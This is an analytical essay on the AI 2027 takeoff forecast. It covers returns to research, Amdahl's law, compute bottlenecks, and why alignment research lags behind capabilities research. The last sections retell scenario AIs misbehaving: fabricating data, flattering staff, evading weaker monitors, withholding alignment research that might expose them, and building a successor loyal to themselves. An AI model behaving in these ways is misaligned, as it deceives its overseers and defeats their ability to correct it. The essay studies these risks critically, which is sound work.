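The takeoff forecast gives an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the second step, but the 56 is probably a misprint for about 5.6. Even 380 human-only years would take only about 15 calendar years if the multiplier stayed at 25x, and the formula gives 5.9 years with a rising multiplier. An upper end of 5.6 years also fits the forecast's 90th-percentile date of 2034 for the superintelligent researcher.

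The three median times add up to about ten months, but the median forecast for the whole takeoff is thirteen. The forecast is higher because each step could take much longer than its median but can't take less than zero time, so one very slow step adds more to the total than a fast step can save.

The last step takes the least calendar time, although it would take humans alone by far the longest. On average, AI speeds up research about 10 times in the first step, 64 times in the second and nearly 600 times in the third. A fast takeoff therefore requires the speedup to grow faster than the human-only research time.

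### How quickly do returns to research diminish?

Whether the multiplier keeps ahead depends on what takeoff researchers call r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the AI four times as good at research.

Suppose AI does all the research and research speed is proportional to the AI's ability. If r is above 1, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, because the AI's speed grows faster than the work gets harder. Each doubling takes about 59% as long as the previous one with an r of 4, 71% with an r of 2, and 89% with an r of 1.2. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and the feedback loop fades.

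Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an r of about 4. In the earlier stretch of progress described above, 0.58 doublings of effort take AI from the level of the median researcher to that of the best. They count this as a fivefold improvement in research, or 2.32 doublings, and 2.32 divided by 0.58 is about 4.

The fivefold figure is a loose reading of the forecast's survey of researchers. The survey's 6.25x for overall ability would make r about 4.5, and its 3.25x for research taste would make r about 2.9. The forecast uses the smaller figure to get the 250x multiplier, so it doesn't treat this gap consistently.

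Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds supplied the model of diminishing returns, has lower estimates. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his best guess in 2022 was that the value would be 2 when AI can do all AI research, and he later lowered it to 1.2.

Their disagreement is mostly about how to measure progress. Davidson mainly looks at efficiency, such as how much less compute the algorithms of 2025 need to match an AI from 2015. He then doubles his estimate of r to account for AI also becoming more capable at a fixed level of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling it isn't enough. They would rather measure how much more compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match an AI from 2025, and they suspect that for some abilities no amount would be enough. They compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without becoming as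 good as the best chess programs.

They have a point, because the later milestones require AI to do new things, not just do old things more efficiently. But they acknowledge that this kind of progress is harder to measure, and the argument doesn't determine a value for r. Their value of 4 for r follows from the guess that humans would need 5 years for the earlier stretch. With 10 years, r would be about 2.3.

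Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have tried to estimate r from data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was large and the range also included values below 1.

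They also made an estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff. Since late 2022, its compute spending has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two thirds of the weight in research effort. In terms of logarithms, r is then about:

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

A further correction for limited experimental compute cuts their estimates to a third, which puts all of them below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland try to account for limited compute in their multipliers, so applying the same correction to their human-only times would count that limit twice.

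Ho and Whitfill don't think these estimates settle the question. Measuring research by papers about language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and measuring it by OpenAI's staff and spending leaves out the academic research OpenAI draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the underlying model came from studies of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year, while in an intelligence explosion it would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

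Their estimates also measure something narrower than Kokotajlo and Lifland's r. They cover efficiency gains, which let a company run more copies of an AI, while the takeoff forecast is mostly about AIs that are better at research. Ho and Whitfill say that accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r, because smarter AIs might be worth far more than extra copies, but intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

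### What a lower r does to the 19 years

The table below shows the size of the disagreement more clearly by putting different values of r into Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula. It keeps their estimate of 10 years of past research, their fivefold gap between the median and best researchers, and the multipliers of 25x and 250x.

| Value of r | Human-only time from median to superhuman researcher | Human-only time from superhuman to superintelligent researcher | Calendar time for the second step |
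|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 years | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | 12 years | 89 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.2 | 28 years | about 520 years | 8 years |
| 1 | 40 years | 1,200 years | 19 years |

With an r of 2, the second step alone takes longer than the forecast's median for the whole takeoff. With an r of 1.2, AI research still accelerates, but reaching the superintelligent researcher takes years instead of months. Davidson uses different milestones and multipliers, so these aren't his forecasts. In work forthcoming in April 2025, he gave a 50% chance that fully automating AI research would fit three years of normal AI progress into one.

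Kokotajlo and Lifland correctly say that an r of 2 is within their range of uncertainty. An r of 1.2 is outside their 80% interval, because it would require 28 human-only years for the earlier stretch and the interval ends at 25. An r below 1 would require more than 40 years, which has only about a 5% chance under their distribution. For comparison, Davidson's 2023 report gave a 35% chance that software progress alone would not lead to a runaway acceleration. So although the forecast's range of dates is very wide, it implies fairly high confidence that the feedback loop will keep accelerating.

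Kokotajlo and Lifland also discuss GATE, a model of AI automation that Epoch released shortly before AI 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) explains that both GATE and Davidson's model divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much AI must improve to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In GATE, software research depends on how much money the economy invests in it, so better software doesn't directly speed up further research, which makes takeoff slower. GATE's default settings also limit software to 10,000 times today's efficiency, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model.

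Two critics of fast takeoff, Erdil and Barnett, argued that r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiments and data. Even if r started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 before software became ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they expect r to stay well above 1 and that a limit of 10,000 is far too low. Both sides agree that r must eventually fall but disagree about how much AI can improve before it does.

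### Slower forecasts and missing factors

The professional forecasters from FutureSearch expected slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Their date for the superhuman researcher implies that it arrives 0.55 years after the superhuman coder, compared with 0.3 in the main forecast. Three of them also estimated the time from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent researcher, assuming the former arrives in 2027. Their median was 1 year, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.1 years. These medians put the superintelligent researcher about a year and a half after the superhuman coder, compared with eight months in the main forecast.

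The forecasters predicted a slower second step than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, even though they thought humans alone would need less time for it, 11.5 years (with an interval of 1.75 to 27) compared with 19. Completing 11.5 years of research in one year takes an average multiplier of about 12x, less than half the 25x at which Kokotajlo and Lifland start the step. With only three forecasters, the combined answers may not be exactly consistent, but the forecasters appear to doubt the multipliers more than the human-only times.

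Lifland has also come to expect a slower takeoff. He told AXRP in 2026 that his median estimate for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was two years, with about a one-in-five chance of ten years or more.

The simulation leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's published interval for the first step doesn't reflect it. Including it would make a large difference. The step would take more than nine months if both multipliers were at the low ends of their 90% intervals (3.4x for the superhuman coder and 8x for the superhuman researcher), and less than two months if both were at the high ends (10x and 139x).

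Leaving out growth in compute matters little if takeoff lasts months, since a company can add only so many chips in that time. It matters much more for the forecast's slowest outcomes, which combine stalled software research with compute that never grows, because a takeoff that lasts until the 2030s would include years of new chips and data centres.

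## Would limits on computing power and experiments keep the speedups lower?

A one-year takeoff requires AI to make research hundreds of times as fast. Critics of AI 2027 object that some parts of research won't speed up nearly that much, and that those parts will limit the overall speed. They point to tasks that AI does badly and to experiments, which need chips no matter how good the researcher is. The objection about experiments is harder to answer than the one about tasks, much of which is addressed by the definitions of the milestones.

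### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering and gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes k times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose 10% of AI research stays at its old speed and AI speeds up the other 90% by a factor of 100. The research then takes 10% + 0.9% = 10.9% of the original time, so the overall speedup is about 9.2x. Even if AI did the 90% instantly, the speedup would be only 10x. In general, if a share s of the research stays at its old speed, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/s, however much AI speeds up the rest.

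This limit becomes very strict for AI 2027's larger multipliers. At most 4% of the work can stay at its old speed for a 25x speedup, 0.4% for 250x, and 0.05% for 2,000x, which is a little over a minute of a 40-hour week.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI 2027 makes too little allowance for this. Besides designing and running experiments, companies developing a model also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. The post's author expects some of these activities to be much harder to automate than others. He describes a 2,000x speedup as "pricing to perfection" and notes that Amdahl's law often starts to matter for speedups as small as 2x.

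In the discussion under the post, he gave an example in which research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but no better than people at the other 10, those 10 still make up at least 1% of the original work, so research can't go more than 100 times as fast.

### What the milestones already assume

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the definitions of the milestones rule this example out. A superhuman AI researcher has to outdo the best human researchers at the whole job, including the parts it does worst, and work 30 times as fast. If the 10 weak activities go 30 times as fast, the limit in the example rises from 100x to 3,000x.

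*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* accepts this and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But it adds that its author might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. An AI that is superhuman at every part of AI research is much harder to build than one that is superhuman at most of it. The reply therefore supports the multipliers but gives more reason to doubt the estimate that humans alone would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher.

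Lifland expects the necessary skills to arrive fairly close together. Coding projects that take people months also involve vague goals and intermediate steps that are hard to check, so an AI that can do them would already have much of the judgement that other research requires. This is plausible, but it means the superhuman coder is also a very capable system, which the company has to build without a superhuman coder's help.

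The definitions are a weaker defense of the 5x speedup for the superhuman coder, because humans still choose the experiments at that stage. *When Decades Become Days*, a longer analysis by the same author on the blog Second Thoughts, points out that engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding. Even if AI did 80% of all research work instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland get their 5x mostly from using chips better, which could speed up progress without automating 80% of the work. But their estimate depends on how much computing power companies waste today.

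Lifland said in the discussion that the multiplier covers what researchers and engineers currently do, and that data collection should probably count separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to reduce the need for data from people. If it doesn't, the multiplier could be 250x while data collection, running closer to human speed, delays the next model.

*When Decades Become Days* raises a similar concern about testing AI in the real world. The self-driving car company Waymo rented a parking lot beside apartment buildings in San Francisco, and its idle cars began honking at one another at night. Nobody had anticipated this, and the company discovered it only by operating many cars at once. AI 2027's pace leaves almost no time for such discoveries, so AIs would have to become superhuman at business or biology mostly through simulated practice. This constraint matters more for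 the last step, to superintelligence in every field, than for getting better at AI research.

### Can better experiments get around the limit?

Kokotajlo and Lifland also give an answer that doesn't depend on the definitions. They imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to 2x. They argue that the AI could exceed this limit by choosing much better experiments.

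Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but choosing better experiments reduces it. Suppose a team normally runs 40 experiments to make one discovery, and an AI with better research taste lets it run only 10. The team then makes discoveries four times as fast, even though each experiment takes as long as before.

But better choices save time only on work that shrinks with the number of experiments. Suppose 5% of the work stays the same however few experiments the company runs, perhaps because it has to test each new method at full scale. Then an AI whose experiments were 1,000 times as valuable would still make research less than 20 times as fast. So Kokotajlo and Lifland go too far when they claim that choosing experiments N times as valuable multiplies progress by N "regardless of the rest of the research process". The original post makes the same criticism, arguing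 that research has many parts and that overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each.

AI 2027's takeoff model also needs a very large improvement. Its multiplier rises 80-fold, from 25x to 2,000x, between the superhuman researcher and superintelligence. Its survey gave 3.25x for the step from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's. At that rate, the rise takes about 3.7 such steps, starting from an AI that is already as good as the best human.

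*When Decades Become Days* gives one way that a speedup of 2,500x could happen. The AI would choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment:

10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500

The author calls any one of these a remarkable achievement, but adds that a superintelligence would have better ideas than his. The saving in computing power looks especially ambitious. In AI 2027's list of separate gains, the two factors for smaller experiments multiply to between 1.8x and 6x. With 6x instead of 25x, the example's result falls to 600x.

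### Why extra researchers may not replace chips

One commenter on the LessWrong post compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. He would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast with a billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians, all working at 1,000 times normal speed, even though mathematics involves many different tasks. If AI research is different, something other than the researchers' thinking must hold it back, and the obvious candidate is the computing power for experiments.

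Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research needs both thinking and data from experiments, and that more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips would speed up its research for a while as AI did more of the thinking, until it had to wait for more chips.

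They offer three pieces of evidence:

- AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress of the software fields they compare. Both have grown about three- to fourfold a year.
- Software libraries and AI tools have already automated much of the programming in research, without a dramatic acceleration in science.
- In American manufacturing, labour and capital replace each other only imperfectly. Erdil and Barnett think a similar relationship in AI research would be enough to end a software-only takeoff early.

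None of this is strong evidence about AI research with very capable AIs. Software might have progressed quickly because of the extra computing power, or because the number of researchers grew at the same time. Past automation covered only part of the job, so Amdahl's law predicts a modest gain whether or not computing power is the bottleneck. Epoch AI's article acknowledges that there was no good estimate for AI research and that the evidence is low quality.

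Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments need a lot of computing power and say that their multipliers account for this. They argue that researchers differ greatly in how much they achieve with the same chips, and that AI models keep getting better for a given amount of computing power. This improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies found the better methods while their budgets for experiments were growing quickly. It doesn't show how fast the methods would have improved with the same chips every year.

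Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), in which takeoff is slower because software research depends on investment, uses this equation for software efficiency S:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is investment in software research, θ sets the overall pace, φ makes progress slow down as software improves (if it is positive), and λ controls how much extra investment helps. As AI automates more jobs, the economy grows and can invest more in research.

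*GATE* treats spending on researchers and chips as one investment, so it can't show how well one can replace the other. It cites studies which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months. The model's default limit on software efficiency is 10,000 times today's level, while Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer a limit of a trillion times, and neither figure was measured. If the halving continued at the cited rate, software would reach the default limit in 10 to 18 years and the higher one in 30 to 53 years.

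### How low would the ceiling be?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power. With a σ of 0.5, companies would use about 5% more computing power per researcher, and with a σ of 2, about 20% more. If σ is below 1, research on a fixed stock of chips has a maximum speed, however many researchers there are.

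Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this maximum with a standard economic formula. Let K be computing power and L be research labour, both equal to 1 today, and give them equal weight. Then:

speed of progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the speed approaches 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows this maximum for several values of σ, along with the speed at 900 times today's labour, which AI 2027's company would have with 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast.

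| σ | Maximum speed | Speed with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 5x | 4.5x |
| 0.83 | 32x | 10x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x | 17x |
| 1 | no maximum | 30x |

With the manufacturing figure, even unlimited superintelligent labour would only just reach the 5x that AI 2027 gives the superhuman coder. (Forethought rounds ρ and gets 6x.) Small differences in σ determine which of the later milestones' multipliers are possible. A 25x multiplier needs a σ of at least 0.82, 250x needs at least 0.89 and 2,000x needs at least 0.92.

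The formula can also be used to find the σ that corresponds to each of the two estimates behind AI 2027's 25x. Before the adjustments for skill and diversity, Kokotajlo and Lifland's step-by-step calculation gave 21x for this larger and faster workforce, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.94. Forethought's interviews with five researchers gave about 5x for overall progress, which Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled to 10x for algorithmic progress alone. The 10x corresponds to a σ of 0.83. Both values of σ are higher than the manufacturing figure, but only the one from the step-by-step calculation is high enough to allow speedups of 250x or 2,000x.

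A commenter quoted in the follow-up post argues that much faster and better researchers should bring a large speedup. The commenter's reason is that an AI company with the same chips as OpenAI, but only 300 mediocre researchers who thought 100 times as slowly, would surely fall far behind OpenAI.

This doesn't follow if chips and researchers are hard to substitute. With a σ of 0.7, cutting labour to a hundredth makes progress about 27 times as slow, while multiplying it by 100 makes progress only 3.7 times as fast. The example of the slow company does show a weakness in the formula, though. If its managers gave labour and chips equal weight at their own starting point, they would conclude that they could never go more than 5 times as fast, although OpenAI would already be going 27 times as fast as they are. The maximum speeds in the table therefore depend on both σ and the assumption that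 labour and chips matter equally today.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and fast AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. The economic estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of using smarter ones. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

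A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that efficiency doesn't allow more of them because the largest runs keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of these experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't essential, but it doesn't rule out a σ of 0.7, because research labour grew over the same period and could have made up for part of the loss.

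Forethought also considers a maximum below 10x implausible, given everything researchers could do to use chips better. But that judgement comes partly from conversations with AI researchers, and the note cites Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight friends as evidence that smarter researchers matter a lot, so it isn't an independent check on AI 2027. Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2, which implies a maximum of 32x, and 0, which implies no maximum. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year despite the bottleneck.

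### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Implication |
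|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour easily replaces computing power |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour can't replace these experiments |

The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in their model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments. The two estimates differ so much because, relative to wages, computing power has become far cheaper while experiments near the size of the largest models have become more expensive.

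The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, but the second version requires a measurement of that number. They warn that their estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and they had to infer many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

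The estimate of 2.58 uses somewhat better data, but accounting for the size of the largest models changes it completely, which shouldn't happen if only total computing power mattered.

Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software-only intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1. By an explosion, they mean growth that keeps accelerating without limit. AI 2027 needs only a large finite speedup, which is still possible if σ is below 1 but close enough to it. With a σ of 0.95, the formula above gives a maximum speedup of more than 500,000x.

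More recent theoretical work leaves that question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running AIs as separate bottlenecks that could weaken the feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how the share of research that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves, which would steadily raise the limit Amdahl's law puts on the speedup. It cites Whitfill and Wu on the risk that computing power for experiments will run short, but doesn't include that risk in its model.

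### What better data could settle

Companies could learn about the bottleneck now by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress, or by checking how often small experiments correctly predict the results of large ones. The LessWrong post suggests tracking how many AI research tasks become 1.1x, 1.5x or 2x faster with AI. If AI kept speeding up a wider range of tasks, that would count against the original objection. Better records of how companies divide their chips between research and training would also improve Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

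This evidence would be relevant mainly to the 5x speedup and, to some extent, the 25x. Even for those, it requires a large extrapolation. Forethought notes that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while the 25x speedup involves 900 times as much labour.

The 250x and 2,000x also depend on research taste that no human has. One commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power 10 times as well as the median one, and concluded that an AI two such steps higher would be 100 times as good as the best. AI 2027's survey answer was 3.25x, so two steps would make the AI only about 10 times as good. Better surveys could narrow the gap between these guesses about people, but they couldn't show whether the steps above the best human are as large as the steps below. Kokotajlo and Lifland's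 arguments about the human range, the brain's inefficiencies and the wider space of possible minds make large gains above the best human plausible without establishing how large they would be.

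## How much faster does alignment research go in AI 2027?

AI 2027 doesn't give a number for how much AI speeds up alignment research, since Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff simulation covers only capabilities research. The idea that AI helps alignment research less comes from the story, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe who does the alignment work, who checks it and why it falls behind. AI lets OpenBrain's alignment team code experiments very quickly, but people still have to judge whether a method has worked. If that judgement made up a fifth of the work, alignment research could go at most five times as fast, while capabilities research goes 50 times as fast by September 2027.

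### OpenBrain's plan for using AI

In April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team tries to align Agent-3, the superhuman coder. The aim is for Agent-3 to adopt the Spec, a document in which the company sets out the goals and rules its models should follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues model the team's plan on a 2023 proposal by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were then leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence. It has three steps:

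1. Use existing techniques to align the current model.
2. Test and monitor the model until the team is convinced that it is broadly aligned.
3. Use the model to develop and test better ways of aligning the next one.

The speedup comes in the last step. AI 2027 says Agent-3 could greatly speed up alignment research, especially the coding. But this step depends on the testing before it, which is inconclusive. Agent-3's behaviour is consistent with having adopted the Spec, but also with being a model that will act differently when its circumstances change, or one that is already plotting and waiting. Most people in OpenBrain's inner group accept that it has adopted the Spec because they have no specific evidence against it, and the company starts relying on its alignment research despite the inconclusive tests.

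The honesty training in the story shows why more testing doesn't settle the question. Before the training, Agent-3 sometimes fabricates data, and it also uses statistical tricks to make weak results look exciting. These incidents become rarer as training continues, which could mean that Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. Researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones on well-defined machine learning tasks and train the model accordingly, but they can't do this on vaguer questions, where Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear. When staff ask about the risks of the AI race, it gives a measured answer close to the company's own view that current methods seem to be working well so far.

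In fast experiments, the team builds deliberately misaligned models and tries to correct them. The worst ones behave well during training and testing and then very differently in use. The team learns that its techniques would fail against a model like that, but not whether Agent-3 is one or what would work instead.

### Ten researchers and 200,000 copies

Very few people work on alignment in the story. In January 2027, the inner group with full knowledge of OpenBrain's best model includes 200 of the company's staff:

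| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 140 |
| Security, monitoring and control | 25 |
| Teams that assess dangerous capabilities | 15 |
| Alignment research | 10 |
| Executives | 10 |

In the autumn, the group still has only about ten alignment researchers, meaning people who have spent at least a year thinking about how to align superhuman AI. Many others in the group have trained and tested weaker systems for years but have only recently turned to this problem.

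In a note to the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that these ten can use an army of Agent-3 copies to code experiments rapidly but are "bottlenecked on human judgment", because they can't trust Agent-3 to tell good solutions from those that only appear good. They also write that OpenBrain got into trouble partly by trusting Agent-3's research too much.

In the story, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. If this refers to the work of a single copy and "several" means three to five, ten researchers who did nothing else could check the work of two or three of OpenBrain's 200,000 copies. If each copy did 30 researcher-days of work a day, the team would get through 60 to 100 researcher-days of checked work a day, or six to ten times what it could do alone. This is probably generous, since the factor of 30 is Agent-3's speed at coding and the calculation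 leaves the ten researchers no time to think about anything new.

OpenBrain reduces the load by having the older Agent-2 monitor Agent-3. But Agent-2 is less capable, so the company gets more monitoring of lower quality. The same thing happens one generation later, when Agent-3 monitors Agent-4 and can't understand the internal "language" Agent-4 thinks in.

An appendix on how alignment changes over time gives further reasons why the work lags:

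- Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capabilities research. OpenBrain trained it on a lot of the latter and hardly any of the former, and alignment research is inherently harder to train for.
- The copies of Agent-3 do try, to some extent, to align Agent-4 with the Spec. They fail for much the same reason as the human staff, because they can't judge well enough what has succeeded.
- OpenBrain's leaders are unwilling to give up much capability for safety.
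- Agent-3 has absorbed the company's optimism about alignment from its training.

Agent-4 also deliberately holds back some of the alignment research that might expose or correct it.

Only some of these problems concern the speed of research. If the leaders won't act on a warning, faster research produces the warning sooner but doesn't change the outcome. By October 2027, the alignment team has assembled a case that Agent-4 may be working against the company. In the race ending, OpenBrain responds with a few quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and carries on. Faster alignment research would have helped only if it had produced evidence strong enough to change the committee's vote.

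### Why capabilities research escapes the limit

Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect leftover human work to limit capabilities research for long, because they think AI will become better than people at choosing experiments. In AI 2027, this doesn't remove the limit on alignment research. An AI might be excellent at choosing alignment experiments, but people can't safely let it choose them or interpret the results while they are still trying to find out whether it is honest. Humans therefore have to keep doing the part of research that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect to produce the largest gains in capabilities.

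In June 2027, alignment research depends more on human researchers than capabilities research does. The progress multiplier is 10x by then, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that removing all the human researchers would slow capabilities research by 50%, to about five times the normal rate. If OpenBrain removed its ten alignment researchers, the AIs could still write alignment reports just as quickly, but nobody would know which ones to believe.

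This asymmetry is reasonable because failures in capabilities research are easier to see. When a new training method fails, the next model does badly on its tasks, whereas a model may still pass every test after an alignment method fails. The difference is smaller for research taste, because feedback on it is slow in capabilities research too. A poor decision about a long project can go unnoticed for months, and AI 2027 gives this as a reason why Agent-3 lacks taste at first. AI 2027 assumes that AI overcomes this problem within about half a year, but it makes no similar assumption for alignment, where waiting longer doesn't necessarily reveal the mistake.

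Alignment research does go very fast in one part of the story, when an AI does it for itself. In the race ending, Agent-4 has to design Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. It starts out knowing as little as the humans do about how AI goals work, and it succeeds by November 2027. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, and they don't need a person to approve their conclusions.

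Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland whether this was too convenient, since AIs should probably find alignment hard if people find it very hard. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are related. But he thought that Agent-4 puts in at least 1,000 times as much effort as human researchers could, after adjusting for the quality of the thinking, and he was most confident in this explanation. He also suggested that it might be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to give an AI different ones.

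AI 2027 makes Agent-4's task easier in two further ways. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, rather than trying to copy its own confused mixture of goals. It can also explore designs that contain copies of itself. Comparing Agent-4 with OpenBrain's researchers therefore doesn't isolate the effect of trust, since Agent-4 also has more labour and an easier target.

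### A worked example

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, except for the 50x, which is the progress multiplier for September 2027 in AI 2027's story.

Suppose that people have to do 20% of alignment research themselves at their normal speed, while AI makes the other 80% go 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is then:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50) = 1 / 0.216 ≈ 4.6

In three months, capabilities research would make as much progress as it would in 12.5 years without AI. Alignment research would make 1.2 years' worth.

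The result depends heavily on the 20%, which nobody has measured. The table shows what happens with other values.

| Share of alignment work that people must do | Speedup of alignment research | Alignment progress in three months | Capabilities speedup divided by alignment speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50x | 12.5 years | 1 |
| 1% | 34x | 8.4 years | 1.5 |
| 5% | 14x | 3.6 years | 3.5 |
| 10% | 8.5x | 2.1 years | 5.9 |
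| 20% | 4.6x | 1.2 years | 11 |
| 50% | 2x | 0.5 years | 26 |

If humans still have to do about 2% of the work, the speedup halves from 50x to 25x. So for alignment to fall behind, as the story claims it does, only a small part of alignment work has to stay slow, as long as that part can't be skipped.

Better AI doesn't help much once human work is the bottleneck. Suppose the AI's part of the work went 250 times as fast, the multiplier Kokotajlo and Lifland give the superintelligent AI researcher. With a 20% human share, alignment research would go 4.9 times as fast instead of 4.6. Capabilities research would then go 51 times as fast as alignment research, up from 11 times.

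How much alignment research OpenBrain can do during takeoff therefore depends mainly on how long takeoff lasts. With a maximum speedup of 5x, the median forecast's thirteen-month takeoff would allow at most about 5.4 years' worth. The two-year takeoff that Lifland now considers the median would allow up to 10 years' worth. Capabilities research has to make the same amount of progress in either case, so a slower takeoff gives alignment research more time to keep up.

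The example makes some simplifying assumptions. It assumes that people and AIs take turns. If they worked at the same time, the speedup would be 5x instead of 4.6x, a small difference. It also assumes that AI helps with the other 80% as much as it helps with capabilities research, although Agent-3 is worse at alignment research. Finally, it keeps the human share fixed, but that share could grow as the AIs' work becomes harder to follow, or shrink if researchers find tests they can rely on.

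The two speedups also compare each kind of research with its own pace without AI, so they don't reflect that OpenBrain's inner group has 14 times as many people on capabilities as on alignment. Nor do they show how much alignment research is enough, which could be less than 1.2 years' worth or more than 12.5, depending on how hard the problem is.

### How the slowdown ending closes the gap

In the other ending, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes in October 2027 to slow down. OpenBrain then changes who does alignment research and what kind of AI they study.

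OpenBrain quickly brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who multiply its alignment expertise by five and add different views. The larger team can explore and debate dozens of approaches at once. Part of its early progress comes from Agent-4. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictions, and discover that it has largely worked out how to interpret the insides of AI models, and that people can understand much of what it found.

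OpenBrain also builds Safer-1, a model that has to reason in English so that people can read its reasoning, and avoids training it to make that reasoning look good. Agent-3 and Agent-4 instead pass long lists of numbers from one step of their thinking to the next, a method the story calls neuralese. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because most of its training is the same as before, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. It is also less useful for capabilities research, with a multiplier of 20x compared with Agent-4's 70x.

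The researchers then use Safer-1 to find a better training method. They train a model, read its reasoning to see which parts of the Spec it has adopted, and try again with a different version of the training, producing many misaligned models along the way. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest changes that the final method might include, such as making it harder for a model to tell that it is in training, or using 40% of the computing power for alignment training instead of 1%.

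Hundreds more alignment researchers join in December. By January 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-2. Its reasoning is also readable, and it really has adopted the Spec. It is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

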